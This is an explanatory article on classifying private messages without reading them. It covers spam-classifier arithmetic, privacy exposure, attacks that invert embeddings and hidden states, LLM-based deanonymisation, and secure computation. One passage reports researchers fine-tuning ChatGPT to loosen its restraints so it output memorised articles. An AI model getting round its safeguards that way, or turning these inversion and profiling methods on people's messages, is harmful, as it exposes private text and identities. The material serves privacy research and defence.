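# Classifying private messages without reading them: privacy risks and cryptographic protection

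## How a message classifier works and who takes part

Message classification is the automatic sorting of e-mails, text messages and chats into categories. A spam filter, for example, takes in an e-mail and returns "spam" or "not spam". That answer is the label, and the software that produces it is a classifier. Engineers build most classifiers today with machine learning. They collect example messages that people have already labelled, and an algorithm works out which signs go with which label, so the engineers don't have to write the sorting rules by hand. The result, essentially a file of numbers, is the model.

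Classifying a message involves two parties. The client is the person who holds the message, or that person's phone or computer. The provider, usually a company, owns the model and runs the service. Ordinarily, the provider stores the text and runs the model on its own servers, then acts on the label. This is fast and inexpensive to run, but it gives the provider the full text of every message. Some research in cryptography tries to produce the same label without revealing the text to the provider.

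### From words to a label

A small spam model, invented here for illustration, receives the message "Claim your free prize before lunch". The software first puts the message in lower case and splits it into six words. Many classifiers also keep each pair of neighbouring words ("claim your", "your free" and so on), because a pair can have a meaning that its two words lack. The five pairs here bring the total to eleven items.

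The software then compares the eleven items with the lexicon, the provider's list of words and word pairs that count for or against a label. For each entry, it records a 1 if the entry occurs in the message and a 0 if it doesn't. The invented lexicon has six entries, each with a weight that is positive if the entry suggests spam and negative if it suggests otherwise.

| Lexicon entry | In the message? | Weight | Contribution |
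|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| prize | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| claim | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| gift card | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| lunch | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| meeting | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |

The second column is the feature vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which replaces the message in the steps that follow. It leaves out "your" and "before" because they are not on the list, and it does not record word order.

The contributions add up to 3.2. The model then adds one more number, the intercept (also called the bias), which belongs to no word and sets how much evidence it takes before anything counts as spam. Here it is −2.5, so the score is 0.7. In symbols, with x for the feature vector, w for the weights and b for the intercept:

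score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

The last step compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is zero, the first message's score of 0.7 is above it, so the message is labelled "spam". "Are you free for lunch?" scores 1.2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2.8 and is labelled an ordinary message, although it shares two listed words with the first message.

This is logistic regression, a standard method for classifying text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) follows the usual presentation, in which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The prize message gets 0.67 and the lunch invitation 0.06, and a message is labelled spam if its probability is above 0.5. A score of zero gives exactly 0.5, so this rule always agrees with checking whether the score is positive, and anyone who wants only the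 label can skip the sigmoid.

Features can describe more than individual words and can take values other than zero and one. Jurafsky and Martin's example, a film review, uses six features, including the number of pronouns and the length of the text. Like logistic regression, two other common methods, Naive Bayes and linear support vector machines, compute a weighted sum once trained, though they learn their weights differently, as Gupta, Fingler and colleagues (2016) note in their paper on *Pretzel*, a system for filtering encrypted e-mail.

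A real lexicon has more than six entries, but it can still be short. Reich, Todoki and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, trained classifiers on 10,000 tweets, 60% of them marked as hate speech against women or immigrants. The tweets contained 123,482 different words and word pairs. The researchers ranked these by how well each one distinguished hateful tweets from the rest, and kept as few as 50. A logistic regression model with 50 single words labelled 72.4% of tweets correctly, a modest improvement on the 60% that comes from labelling every tweet hateful.

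### Language models in place of word lists

Some of the errors come from the method itself. "Mum got a text to claim a free prize, is it a scam?" contains three of the spam words and none of the innocent ones. The invented model gives it a score of 2.2 and a spam probability of 0.90, both higher than the spam itself gets. Using word pairs helps a little, but a list still can't properly represent who is saying what about whom.

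Classifiers built on language models do not need a hand-made list of features. The software splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that covers almost any text, and looks up a row of numbers for each token. The network then passes these rows through many layers of arithmetic that change each token's numbers according to the tokens around it, so "free" next to "prize" ends up with different numbers from "free" next to "lunch". The result is an embedding, a list of often several hundred or several thousand numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The network learns what each number stands for during training, which saves people the considerable effort of designing features by hand.

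A common design ends with a small logistic regression, which multiplies the embedding by weights, adds an intercept and compares the result with a threshold. Another method is to give a large language model the message and an instruction such as "say whether this is a scam", then use its reply as the label. Jurafsky and Martin call the second method powerful, but warn that such models often hallucinate and may be unable to explain the label they gave.

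Replacing the word list with a neural network matters for privacy in two ways. The provider's secret is now the network's weights instead of a list to match against the message. And the half-dozen multiplications of the spam example become millions or billions, which is a serious problem if each one has to be done under encryption. Word lists are a credible option, though. When Reich and colleagues chose one, they could point to earlier work in which logistic regression on words and short phrases detected hate speech about as well as the neural networks of the time. That comparison predates today's language models.

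### Who wants the label

In spam and scam filtering, the client wants the classification result. Google's page *Email that keeps your private information safe* says Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam e-mails a minute. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which Meta (2026) described in August, classifies messages from people outside the user's contacts and shows warnings in the chat. The other person can't see these warnings. WhatsApp receives anonymous totals of how many warnings appeared and what users did about them, but it learns of a particular warning only if the user reports the chat.

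Who receives the label depends on the application. For hate speech and bullying it is mostly the platform, which can then remove a post or suspend an account; in Reich and colleagues' experiments the provider receives the label. Researchers have also trained classifiers to infer from people's writing whether they are depressed or suicidal, and that label might go to a doctor, a crisis service or a relative. Parental-control apps scan the messages on a child's phone and alert the parents to signs of drug use, sexting or suicide. The child holds the message, a company owns the model, and the parents, who are neither client nor provider, get the label. Schools that monitor pupils' accounts are in much the same position as the parents. Reich and colleagues also mention detecting terrorist threats, where the label would presumably go to the police.

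Gupta and colleagues treat advertising as a classification problem with 2,208 possible labels, taken from Google's public list of topics. In their design, the provider learns the topic of an e-mail, while the client learns whether it is spam.

Who receives the label is a separate choice from how it is computed. Reich and colleagues note that their method can deliver the label to the provider, the client or a third party, or split it between the provider and the client so that neither knows it. This choice also affects how far the client can be expected to cooperate. Someone who wants scam warnings has every reason to give the classifier the true message, but someone whose account is at stake may have a reason to alter it.

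### What each side has to hide

The client's message is personal. Classification is unusual because the provider receives much more information than it needs. To filter spam, it needs only one bit, yes or no, but it takes in the whole text to get it. It does this for every message because nobody can tell in advance which one is the scam, so the question about Mum's text goes through along with the prize offer.

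The provider's secrets are the lexicon and the weights, and the first reason to protect them is commercial. Gupta and colleagues observe that a provider may have invested in training its filter and not want to publish it. Kun (2026), in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption*, raises the same concern that a proprietary model may leak if it is sent to people's phones.

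Another reason is that a filter works less well against people who know what is in it. In the invented model, "meeting" carries a weight of −1.9. A spammer who knew this could write "Claim your free prize before the lunch meeting", and the score would drop from 0.7 to −1.2, below the threshold, without changing the offer. Real spammers do something similar without seeing the weights. Gupta and colleagues mention that the Graham-Robinson filter, a widely used Naive Bayes design, originally included a defence against spam that hides a short message inside a long innocent text.

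The model may also reveal information about the people whose messages trained it. Meta, for instance, trains Scam Alert on scam conversations that users have reported. If an algorithm picks lexicon entries from private messages, a surname or street name that is common in those messages could become an entry, visible to anyone who sees the lexicon.

Some providers have a stronger case than others for keeping their classifiers secret. Gupta and colleagues concede that a determined outsider can infer a spam filter even if it is kept secret. Meta publishes the weights of Scam Alert so that independent researchers can check that the model detects only scams. If the lexicon is hidden, the client has to trust that a list of scam words does not also contain the name of a trade union. Still, many providers will not publish their models, and for them the model needs as much protection as the message.

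### Why ordinary encryption does not settle it

Most e-mail already travels encrypted. Gmail uses TLS (transport-layer security) by default, and Google's *Learn about email encryption in Gmail* explains that TLS encrypts the connection while a message moves between mail servers. This prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading the message, but the provider's server is one end of the connection, so the message arrives there readable and the provider can run its spam filter on it. Gmail can also read messages under a stronger option for work and school accounts, in which Google hosts the keys that unlock them. It uses those keys to decrypt the mail and run its abuse protections.

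With end-to-end encryption, only the people in the conversation can decrypt the messages, so the provider's filter can't read them either. Gmail offers some organisations a near equivalent, client-side encryption, in which the organisation manages the keys and Google never has access to them or to the decrypted content. According to Google's *Learn about Gmail Client-side encryption*, users who receive an attachment this way see a warning that encrypted e-mails can't be scanned for viruses, and Gmail's smart features and Google's AI products are unavailable for such messages. Cruder filtering is still possible. Gmail blocks many attachment types by their file extension, and a filter could use the subject line, time and recipients, which get no additional encryption.

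Messaging companies have resolved this conflict in opposite ways. In May 2026, end-to-end encryption came to texts between Apple and Android phones sent over RCS, the successor to SMS. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*. The same month, Instagram removed end-to-end encryption from direct messages. Meta's stated reason was that few people had switched it on, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*, but *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) points out that the change also makes automated scanning possible again. TikTok openly cited safety when it declined to introduce end-to-end encryption, saying it would limit the company's ability to detect harmful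 activity, according to Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram*.

Running the classifier on the client's own device, as WhatsApp does with Scam Alert, avoids the choice between the two. This works for Scam Alert because the model is small and Meta is willing to publish it. A larger model may not fit on a phone, and a secret model is no longer safe once it is on one. For AI features that need more computing power, companies propose sealed hardware on their own servers. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), also written for the EFF, doubts the protection this promises.

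In 2016, Gupta and colleagues argued that providers were wrong about the conflict between encrypting e-mail and classifying it. In their design, the recipient's device decrypts the e-mail, then computes the label jointly with the provider, each contributing its secret in protected form. The cryptographic tools include secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking pieces, and homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. For the invented spam model, the two parties would have to match six hidden list entries against eleven hidden message items, add up the weights of the matches and compare the total with zero, without revealing the list to the device or the words to the provider. The question is whether they can do this accurately without using too much computation or bandwidth.

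## What an ordinary classifier exposes

Suppose someone texts a friend "Skipping lunch, the clinic moved my scan to two", and the invented spam model checks the message on the provider's server. The only listed word is "lunch", so the score is −1.5 − 2.5 = −4.0 and the message goes through. The provider now has the one bit it needed, but it also has several other records of the message, some of which last far longer than the fraction of a second classification takes.

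### One message through a conventional service

The table lists the records a typical service can create as it handles a message. A careful provider deletes most of them quickly, but an ordinary design allows all of them.

| Where | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Message server | Full text, sender, recipient, time | Administrators, and anyone who breaks in |
| Logs and backups | Parts of the text, sometimes all of it | Engineers, storage contractors |
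| Feature vector | Which listed words occur | Anyone who also has the lexicon |
| Embedding | The meaning, and often the exact words | Engineers, any company that hosts the database |
| Label and score | "Not spam", −4.0 | Whoever acts on the label |
| Review queue | Full text and a reviewer's verdict | Reviewers, who may be contractors |
| Training set | Full text, possibly for years | Engineers, and in part the later users of the model |

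Logs are easy to overlook. When a classifier crashes on a message, the program often writes that message to a log file so that an engineer can find the cause. Backups then copy the file, so the message can remain in a backup for months after the client deletes it.

The feature vector here is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which reveals almost nothing because the lexicon is about prizes. For the same message, a health-topic classifier's vector would have a 1 for "clinic" and another for "scan". How much a feature vector reveals depends on the lexicon, which the provider always has.

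The provider can see a message's sender, recipient and time without reading it. A text to a clinic, a reply, then a text to a sister at midnight suggests a lot about the sender. Encrypting the computation doesn't remove this exposure, because the provider still knows which client asked for a label and when. The label, which someone has to receive, can also be the most sensitive information exposed, for instance when the classifier looks for suicide risk.

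### How a stored message does harm

In the simplest case, an employee looks up an ex-partner's records. Access rules reduce this risk, but someone has to be able to open the records to keep the service running. Outsiders can break in or find an unsecured database. Courts and police can demand whatever a provider holds, apart from any laws on scanning private messages, and public bodies often have to release records to anyone who asks.

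A case in Vancouver, Washington, involved two of these routes. The school district there used Gaggle Safety Management, software that roughly 1,500 American school districts use to monitor the online activity of about 6 million students, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025). Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times, who reported the story with Lurye of the AP, told the radio station KNKX (2025) that the software covers anything students type on their school devices, at school or at home. Its classifiers check for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide and alert school staff. One student had typed "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" into a search engine.

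The alerts were meant for school staff, but the reporters filed a public records request about the software and received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, unredacted. According to the AP's summary in Newsday, anyone with the link could read the documents because no password or firewall protected them. The Hechinger Report, which also ran the investigation, describes students using the laptops to cope with personal troubles as well as for schoolwork.

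Encrypted classification would have fixed only part of this. It could keep the company from seeing messages that raise no alarm, which are presumably the great majority. But a school that receives an alert wants to read the text that triggered it, and that text ends up in a file that someone has to protect.

An organisation can reuse the private messages it holds for another purpose without a break-in or a court order. Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people in distress by text message, shared data from its conversations with Loris.ai, which makes customer-service software. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand the mood of a chat. The charity ended the arrangement in early 2022, days after Politico reported on it. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*,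 a founding member of the charity's board wrote that "we were wrong to share texter data with Loris.ai", and added that no sharing had taken place since an earlier change of leadership.

The charity said it had "fully scrubbed and anonymized" the data and that Loris could use it only in an environment the charity controlled. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, replied that commercial use of such messages is unethical however thoroughly they are scrubbed. It also pointed out that the partnership included financial support and part ownership of Loris. Trujillo (2025), writing for Crisis Text Line in a medical journal, says the charity required Loris to return or delete the data and never gained financially. The two sides disagree about whether texters had meaningfully agreed to this use of their messages. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether scrubbing works.

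### Taking out the names

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested how much language models can infer about people from their writing. They took 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled each person's age, sex, location, income and four other traits by hand. Then they asked nine models to guess the traits from the comments. GPT-4, the best of them, got 85.5% of the traits right on its first guess and 95.2% within three. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

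The researchers next ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool from Microsoft, set to remove places, people, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool worked best where the writer had stated the fact outright. On the traits that human labellers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, because the clues were turns of phrase rather than names the tool could delete.

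These results are for whole profiles, averaging eleven comments each, from forums that the researchers chose because people there tend to mention personal details. One message about a scan gives a model much less information, but a provider that filters all of someone's mail is in a better position to infer such details than Staab and colleagues were. They also found that the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers, which makes profiling everyone affordable.

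*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that the first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred details, and one of three guesses was right for 94.3%. Marital status was guessed correctly more than 90% of the time, but the first guess at how often the person gets emotional support was right only 39.6% of the time. These percentages cover only details for which there was an inference to check, so they don't show how much about a person can be guessed.

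A text can also reveal who wrote it after direct identifiers are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers and gave a summary of each profile to an AI agent with web search. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. The researchers warn that these users are much easier to identify than most people, since someone who links a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide.

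Their smaller experiment is closer to the helpline's situation. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 who talked about past research and, judging the matches by hand, counted nine correct identifications and two wrong ones. The rate probably doesn't carry over to people texting a helpline, who don't have published papers to match against. But the experiment shows that some writers can still be identified after their names are removed, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones. The text could be rewritten more heavily, but that would make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

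### Hashing the words

Another idea is for the client's device to hash each word of the message and send the provider only the hashes. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and there is no practical way to run a good hash function backwards. The provider would hash its lexicon in the same way and look for matches, and it would seem to learn nothing about the words that don't match.

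The flaw is that the provider must know the function to hash its own lexicon, so it can also hash a whole dictionary. It can then identify words by matching hashes, without reversing the function.

The formula that Reich and colleagues used in their hate-speech experiments is simple enough to try by hand. It turns a number N, made from the word by a standard hash called SHA-224, into

h = (972 × N + 52,097) mod 1,301,081

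where "mod" means the remainder after division. A final step shortens the result. To keep the arithmetic small, let N be the word's position in an invented dictionary instead of its SHA-224 value, and leave out the shortening. The provider hashes the dictionary in advance:

| Dictionary word | N | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| clinic | 2,000 | 695,016 |
| lunch | 3,500 | 851,935 |
| scan | 4,210 | 240,974 |
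| school | 4,250 | 279,854 |

For "scan", 972 × 4,210 + 52,097 = 4,144,217, and subtracting 1,301,081 three times leaves 240,974. When the client's device sends 851,935, 695,016 and 240,974, the provider finds them in the right-hand column and reads off "lunch", "clinic" and "scan", even though only "lunch" is in its lexicon.

Using the real SHA-224 value makes no difference to the attack. A computer can hash an English dictionary of 200,000 words in well under a second. Hashing all 40 billion possible pairs of those words takes 40 seconds at a billion hashes a second, a rate well within reach of one graphics card.

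Shortening the hashes gives limited protection. If each hash had only 13 bits, there would be 8,192 possible values, and about 24 dictionary words would share each one. Few combinations of those candidates would make a sensible sentence, and the hashed word pairs would let the provider rule out most of the rest. The classifier would also mistake innocent words for listed ones. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents a thief who steals the hashes without the key from recovering the words, but it doesn't stop a provider that needs the key to hash its lexicon.

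Reich and colleagues avoid the problem because their client never sends a hash. It splits each hash into secret shares, and the provider sees only a random-looking share. They use hashing only to turn words into numbers of equal length, so it doesn't matter that the formula is public.

### Sending numbers instead of text

For classifiers built on language models, the comparable shortcut is to compute the embedding on the client's device and send only that. A list of 1,536 decimal numbers looks meaningless, and many companies store embeddings with outside database services because they assume it is.

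Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how weak this assumption was. Their attacker has an embedding and can run other texts through the model that produced it. The attacker embeds millions of ordinary passages, then trains a language model on the pairs of passages and embeddings to write a text when given its embedding. Embedding 5 million documents cost about $35 at the time.

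This first guess is usually on the right subject but almost never exact, so a second model corrects it. The attacker embeds the guess and gives the second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The model writes a better guess, and the process repeats for up to 50 rounds while the attacker keeps the several candidates closest to the target. The method works because the attacker can check its progress by comparing embeddings, and a guess with exactly the target's embedding is almost certainly the original text.

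With this method, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from embeddings made by an openly available model. With OpenAI's commercial model of the time, they recovered 60.9% of the 32-token passages and 8% of passages of about 81 tokens, though they still recovered many of the individual words. They also tested the attack on short hospital notes to which earlier researchers had added fake patient names. It reproduced 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names.

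The attack still works on newer embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied it to texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short text message. They counted a result as a match if it differed from the original only in capitalization or spacing.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests recovered exactly | General requests recovered exactly |
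|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (the open model from 2023) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts are requests to a chatbot that contain words like "symptom" or "doctor". Many may start the same way, which could make them easier to guess, so the 47.4% is not a rate for medical text in general. But Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept a single candidate each time. Morris and colleagues found that keeping several candidates increased exact recoveries two- to sixfold, so an attacker who ran more rounds and kept more candidates would probably do better.

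Training an inversion model takes days on expensive hardware, and the attacker has to repeat it for every embedding model (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025, *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*). *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no training beforehand. It uses an ordinary language model to suggest likely next words, embeds some of the candidates with the target's embedding model and keeps the ones that come closest to the target embedding. From the results it learns, during the attack, how a local embedding model corresponds to the target's, so it needs fewer queries. Against the same OpenAI model it scored 25.6 out of 100 on a measure of shared word sequences, compared with 13.7 for the best earlier method given only 1,000 training pairs. At that score the attack recovers fragments and seldom a whole sentence, but it worked about as well on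 medical abstracts as on general web text.

According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known reconstruction attack needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A thief who steals vectors made by a private model may well be unable to reconstruct the texts, but a classifier's provider has the access it needs because it owns the model.

Morris and colleagues first tried to defend embeddings by adding random noise. A little noise reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. They presented this as protection only against naive attacks. Kim and colleagues later found that noise, even when calibrated to give a formal privacy guarantee, did not reliably stop their own attack. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for noisy embeddings.

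A variant of the same idea splits the language model in two. The client's device runs the first layers and sends the provider their output, a list of numbers for each token called a hidden state. This exposes more than sending one embedding. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in models of the usual design two different texts almost never produce the same hidden states, so the states hold all the information in the text.

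Nikolaou and colleagues also showed how to recover the text from a model's internal states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until one gives exactly the observed state, then repeats this for each later token, using a shortcut that picks likely candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, the method recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. It did the same for 10-token prompts on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters after checking under 0.22% of the vocabulary. The attacker needs the model's weights and the states at every position, and a provider that shares a model with a phone has both. Recovering a text from the state at the final position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

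Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of 10-token web texts exactly. It was slower and less accurate than the earlier method, but it lets the attacker detect a failed recovery without having the original text. The words it missed were mostly small, common ones such as articles and prepositions. It recovered content words, which matter more for privacy, almost perfectly.

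An eavesdropper can infer personal traits directly from the numbers that represent a text, without reconstructing the text itself. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 authors in an artificial dataset using only the running memory that some language models carry forward from word to word. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age for everyone.

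Embeddings also retain information about who wrote a text, even when the model was trained for another task. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained hate speech detection (HSD) models on Reddit comments and tweets by adapting BERT, a widely used language model. They then trained a logistic regression to identify the author of a text from the embedding each model used to make its decision.

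| Dataset | Always guessing the most frequent author | Ordinary BERT | Hate-speech detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 25 authors | 8.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Reddit, 50 authors | 4.5% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| Twitter, 10 authors | 53.1% | 84.0% | 88.2% |

Authors can be identified from the detectors' embeddings far more accurately than by chance. On Reddit, training for hate speech detection made authors slightly harder to identify than with ordinary BERT, so the signal came from the general language model. The training made authors easier to identify only on Twitter, where three authors wrote 6,595 of the 6,792 tweets, so that result is weak evidence for a general claim.

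Meisenbacher and colleagues also found that 61% of the variation in the Twitter detector's confidence is associated with the author, which they take as a sign that the detector has partly learned who writes hate speech. It could equally mean that some of those ten people write much more hate speech than others, since a perfect detector would then show the same pattern. The probing result is enough to support the privacy argument, however, because a provider that receives embeddings "only to check for hate speech" could also use them to link an anonymous account to a known one.

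### What the finished model keeps

The training set is the last exposure point in the table, and deleting the file doesn't fully remove the risk, because models sometimes memorise pieces of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples and then looked for the ones most likely to be copies. At least 604 samples, about 0.1%, contained memorised text. The largest GPT-2 model had memorised over 18 times as much as the smallest.

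Chat models now refuse or avoid most such output, but they still contain the text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers used OpenAI's public service to train ChatGPT further and loosen its restraints, after which it produced pieces of *New York Times* articles. Checking a model once is also not enough. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found e-mail addresses that could not be extracted soon after the model had seen them but became extractable after it was trained on other text.

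A text classifier can leak some of its training data even though it outputs a label and no text. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, tested this by planting made-up sentences, known as canaries, in a classifier's training data and trying to recover them. The attacker must already know part of a sentence and its label. Suppose a training message labelled "urgent" read "the spare key is under the blue pot". The attacker submits "the spare key is under the" with one candidate word after another and notes how confident the classifier is in "urgent" for each. A model that has memorised the sentence will tend to be most confident when the word is right, so the attacker keeps that word and moves on to the next. The attack succeeded "to some extent", which is less alarming than the results for models that write text.

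Secure inference does not address any of this. It hides the new message from the provider and the model from the client, but it returns the same answer the model would have given without encryption. If that answer includes the classifier's confidence, the attack on the key under the blue pot works just as well. Reich and colleagues say explicitly that their method protects the messages people submit for classification and not the people in the training data. For those people they point to differential privacy, a family of techniques that add enough noise to keep any one person's data from changing the result much. The provider also needs training messages, so even a service that classifies every new message without reading it, as Scam Alert does, may depend on a store of reported chats that people at the company can read.

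## Stating what must stay hidden, and from whom

"Private spam filtering" can mean several things. The provider might learn a message's label without seeing its text, or it might learn neither. It might keep the lexicon secret or publish it, as Meta publishes the weights of Scam Alert. Designers have to settle these points before they choose a protocol, because a security proof covers only the requirements they stated.

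### Input, model and output privacy

Input privacy means that the provider learns neither the message nor partial facts about it, such as which words on the provider's list it contains. Reich and colleagues describe an earlier system, built on homomorphic encryption, that took 19 minutes to classify a tweet and still showed the provider which words on its list appeared in the tweet.

Model privacy means that the client does not learn the lexicon, the weights or the intercept, but it seldom means hiding the algorithm. In Gupta and colleagues' e-mail system, everyone knows which algorithm the filter uses, and only the numbers inside it are secret. Cryptography can hide the algorithm too, but they judged that this would take far too many resources.

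Output privacy means that the label reaches only the people who are supposed to have it. A protocol can hide the text perfectly and still reveal the label to others.

### Comparison with an honest outsider

"The provider learns nothing else" is hard to define because the provider may already know that the message is in English and that it came from a clinic, and no protocol can take that knowledge away. Cryptographers therefore compare the protocol with an imaginary arrangement that is safe by definition.

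Security can be defined by imagining an outsider who is perfectly honest and cannot be bribed or hacked. The client privately gives the outsider the message, and the provider privately gives it the model. The outsider works out the label, gives it to the agreed recipient and reveals nothing else. No such outsider exists, so the client and the provider run a protocol with each other instead. The protocol is secure if neither of them learns more from it than the outsider would have told them.

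Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on such proofs, explains how to make this precise. A party's view is everything it has in front of it during the protocol: its own input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. A simulator is a program that gets only that party's input and output and has to write a convincing fake of the view. For a provider with model M and a client with text x, the requirement is

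simulator(M, provider's output) ≈ provider's view when the client's text is x

where ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. If the provider could have written the whole exchange itself, the exchange taught it nothing. A second simulator has to do the same for the client, and the label has to be correct.

Suppose the client simply sends the feature vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0) from the prize message, and the provider computes the label. The simulator is given the lexicon, the weights and the label "spam". But 21 of the 64 possible feature vectors give "spam" in the invented model, so the simulator cannot determine which one to write down, and the protocol fails.

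Suppose the client wants to send the code for "clinic", which was 695,016 in the hashing example. It draws a random number, say 412,300, and sends only the difference, 282,716. The subtraction wraps around at 1,301,081, so every result is equally likely, and the simulator can fake the message by drawing a random number from the same range. The proof by Reich and colleagues uses the same idea. Every message in their protocol looks random to the party receiving it, except the last one, which reveals the label, and the simulator already has the label.

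The definition doesn't cover whether the agreed output is harmless. If the outsider returned the score instead of the label, the provider would receive 0.7, and only three of the 64 feature vectors give that score. A protocol that revealed the score would still meet the definition, since the outsider would have revealed it too.

### The outsider for a hate-speech filter

Reich and colleagues specify everything their outsider does for logistic regression. The client gives it a set of words and word pairs, each encoded at a fixed length. The provider gives it a lexicon encoded the same way, with the weights and the intercept. When one party's input arrives, the outsider notifies the other party and ignores anything further from the sender. It then builds the feature vector, computes the score as in the spam example and gives the provider only the score's sign. The client receives no output.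 For the prize message, the provider would learn "positive", and neither the feature vector nor the 0.7 would leave the outsider.

Both parties know three numbers from the start, which the definition does not require hiding: the number of items in the client's set (m), the number of lexicon entries (n), and the length of each code in bits. The kind of model and the hash function are also public, as are the rules for splitting a message into words, because the client's device has to apply them.

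Of these, m matters most to the client. A provider that sees m = 11 can usually tell that the message has six words, as the prize message does. Length can also hint at the label. Resende, Railsback and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Privacy-Preserving Text Classification based on Secure Multiparty Computation*, built an SMS spam filter and tested it on 5,574 messages. After the software dropped filler words such as "the" and "to", ordinary messages averaged 8 words and spam averaged 14.7. Only the client should learn the label in their design, but a provider that sees m = 15 can make a reasonable guess at it.

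Leaving m out of the protocol's messages would not help, because the traffic gives it away. Feature extraction in this design takes

4 × m × n × (code length − 1) + m + n

bits of communication, and the remaining steps depend on n but not on m. With a lexicon of 369 words and 14-bit codes, a message of 8 words takes about 31 kilobytes in all and one of 16 words about 50. Anyone watching the encrypted connection can estimate the length from that.

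Lindell remarks that some leakage of length is unavoidable, as it is in ordinary encryption. In *Hiding the Input-Size in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Lindell, Nissim and Orlandi point out that the size of an input can be confidential too. They suggest that researchers had left size out of their definitions because of a folklore belief that hiding it was impossible, which the paper challenges. The simple remedy is to pad every input with fake entries until all are the same size. Their slides on the work note that padding requires an upper limit on size and is inherently inefficient. The first drawback hardly matters for text messages, because an SMS has a maximum length.

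The lexicon size n reveals less, although a client that sees n change knows the provider has updated the model. The code length reveals nothing about any particular message, but it affects accuracy. With 14-bit codes and a 5,200-word lexicon, an unlisted word would have about a 27% chance of sharing a code with a listed one.

### Sending the label elsewhere

In Reich and colleagues' definition, the outsider reports the result to the provider. In the SMS filter, only the client learns the result. The simulator for the provider therefore gets no label and has to simulate the provider's entire view from the model alone, so the provider learns nothing about the text beyond the public sizes. However, the client now learns one bit of information about the provider's model with every message.

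Gupta and colleagues use both arrangements and count the bits each one reveals. Their spam filter gives the client at most one bit per e-mail, and their topic classifier gives the provider at most log₂ 2,208 bits, or about 11. They don't guarantee anything about what those bits mean, so a provider could design its "topics" to pick out something private.

The label can also stay split between the two parties. One party's share is a random bit. The other's is the opposite bit if the message is spam and the same bit if it isn't, so neither share alone reveals the label. In Resende and colleagues' summary, the client learns the label, but their formal definition ends one step earlier, when the outsider gives each party its share. The provider must then send its share to the client.

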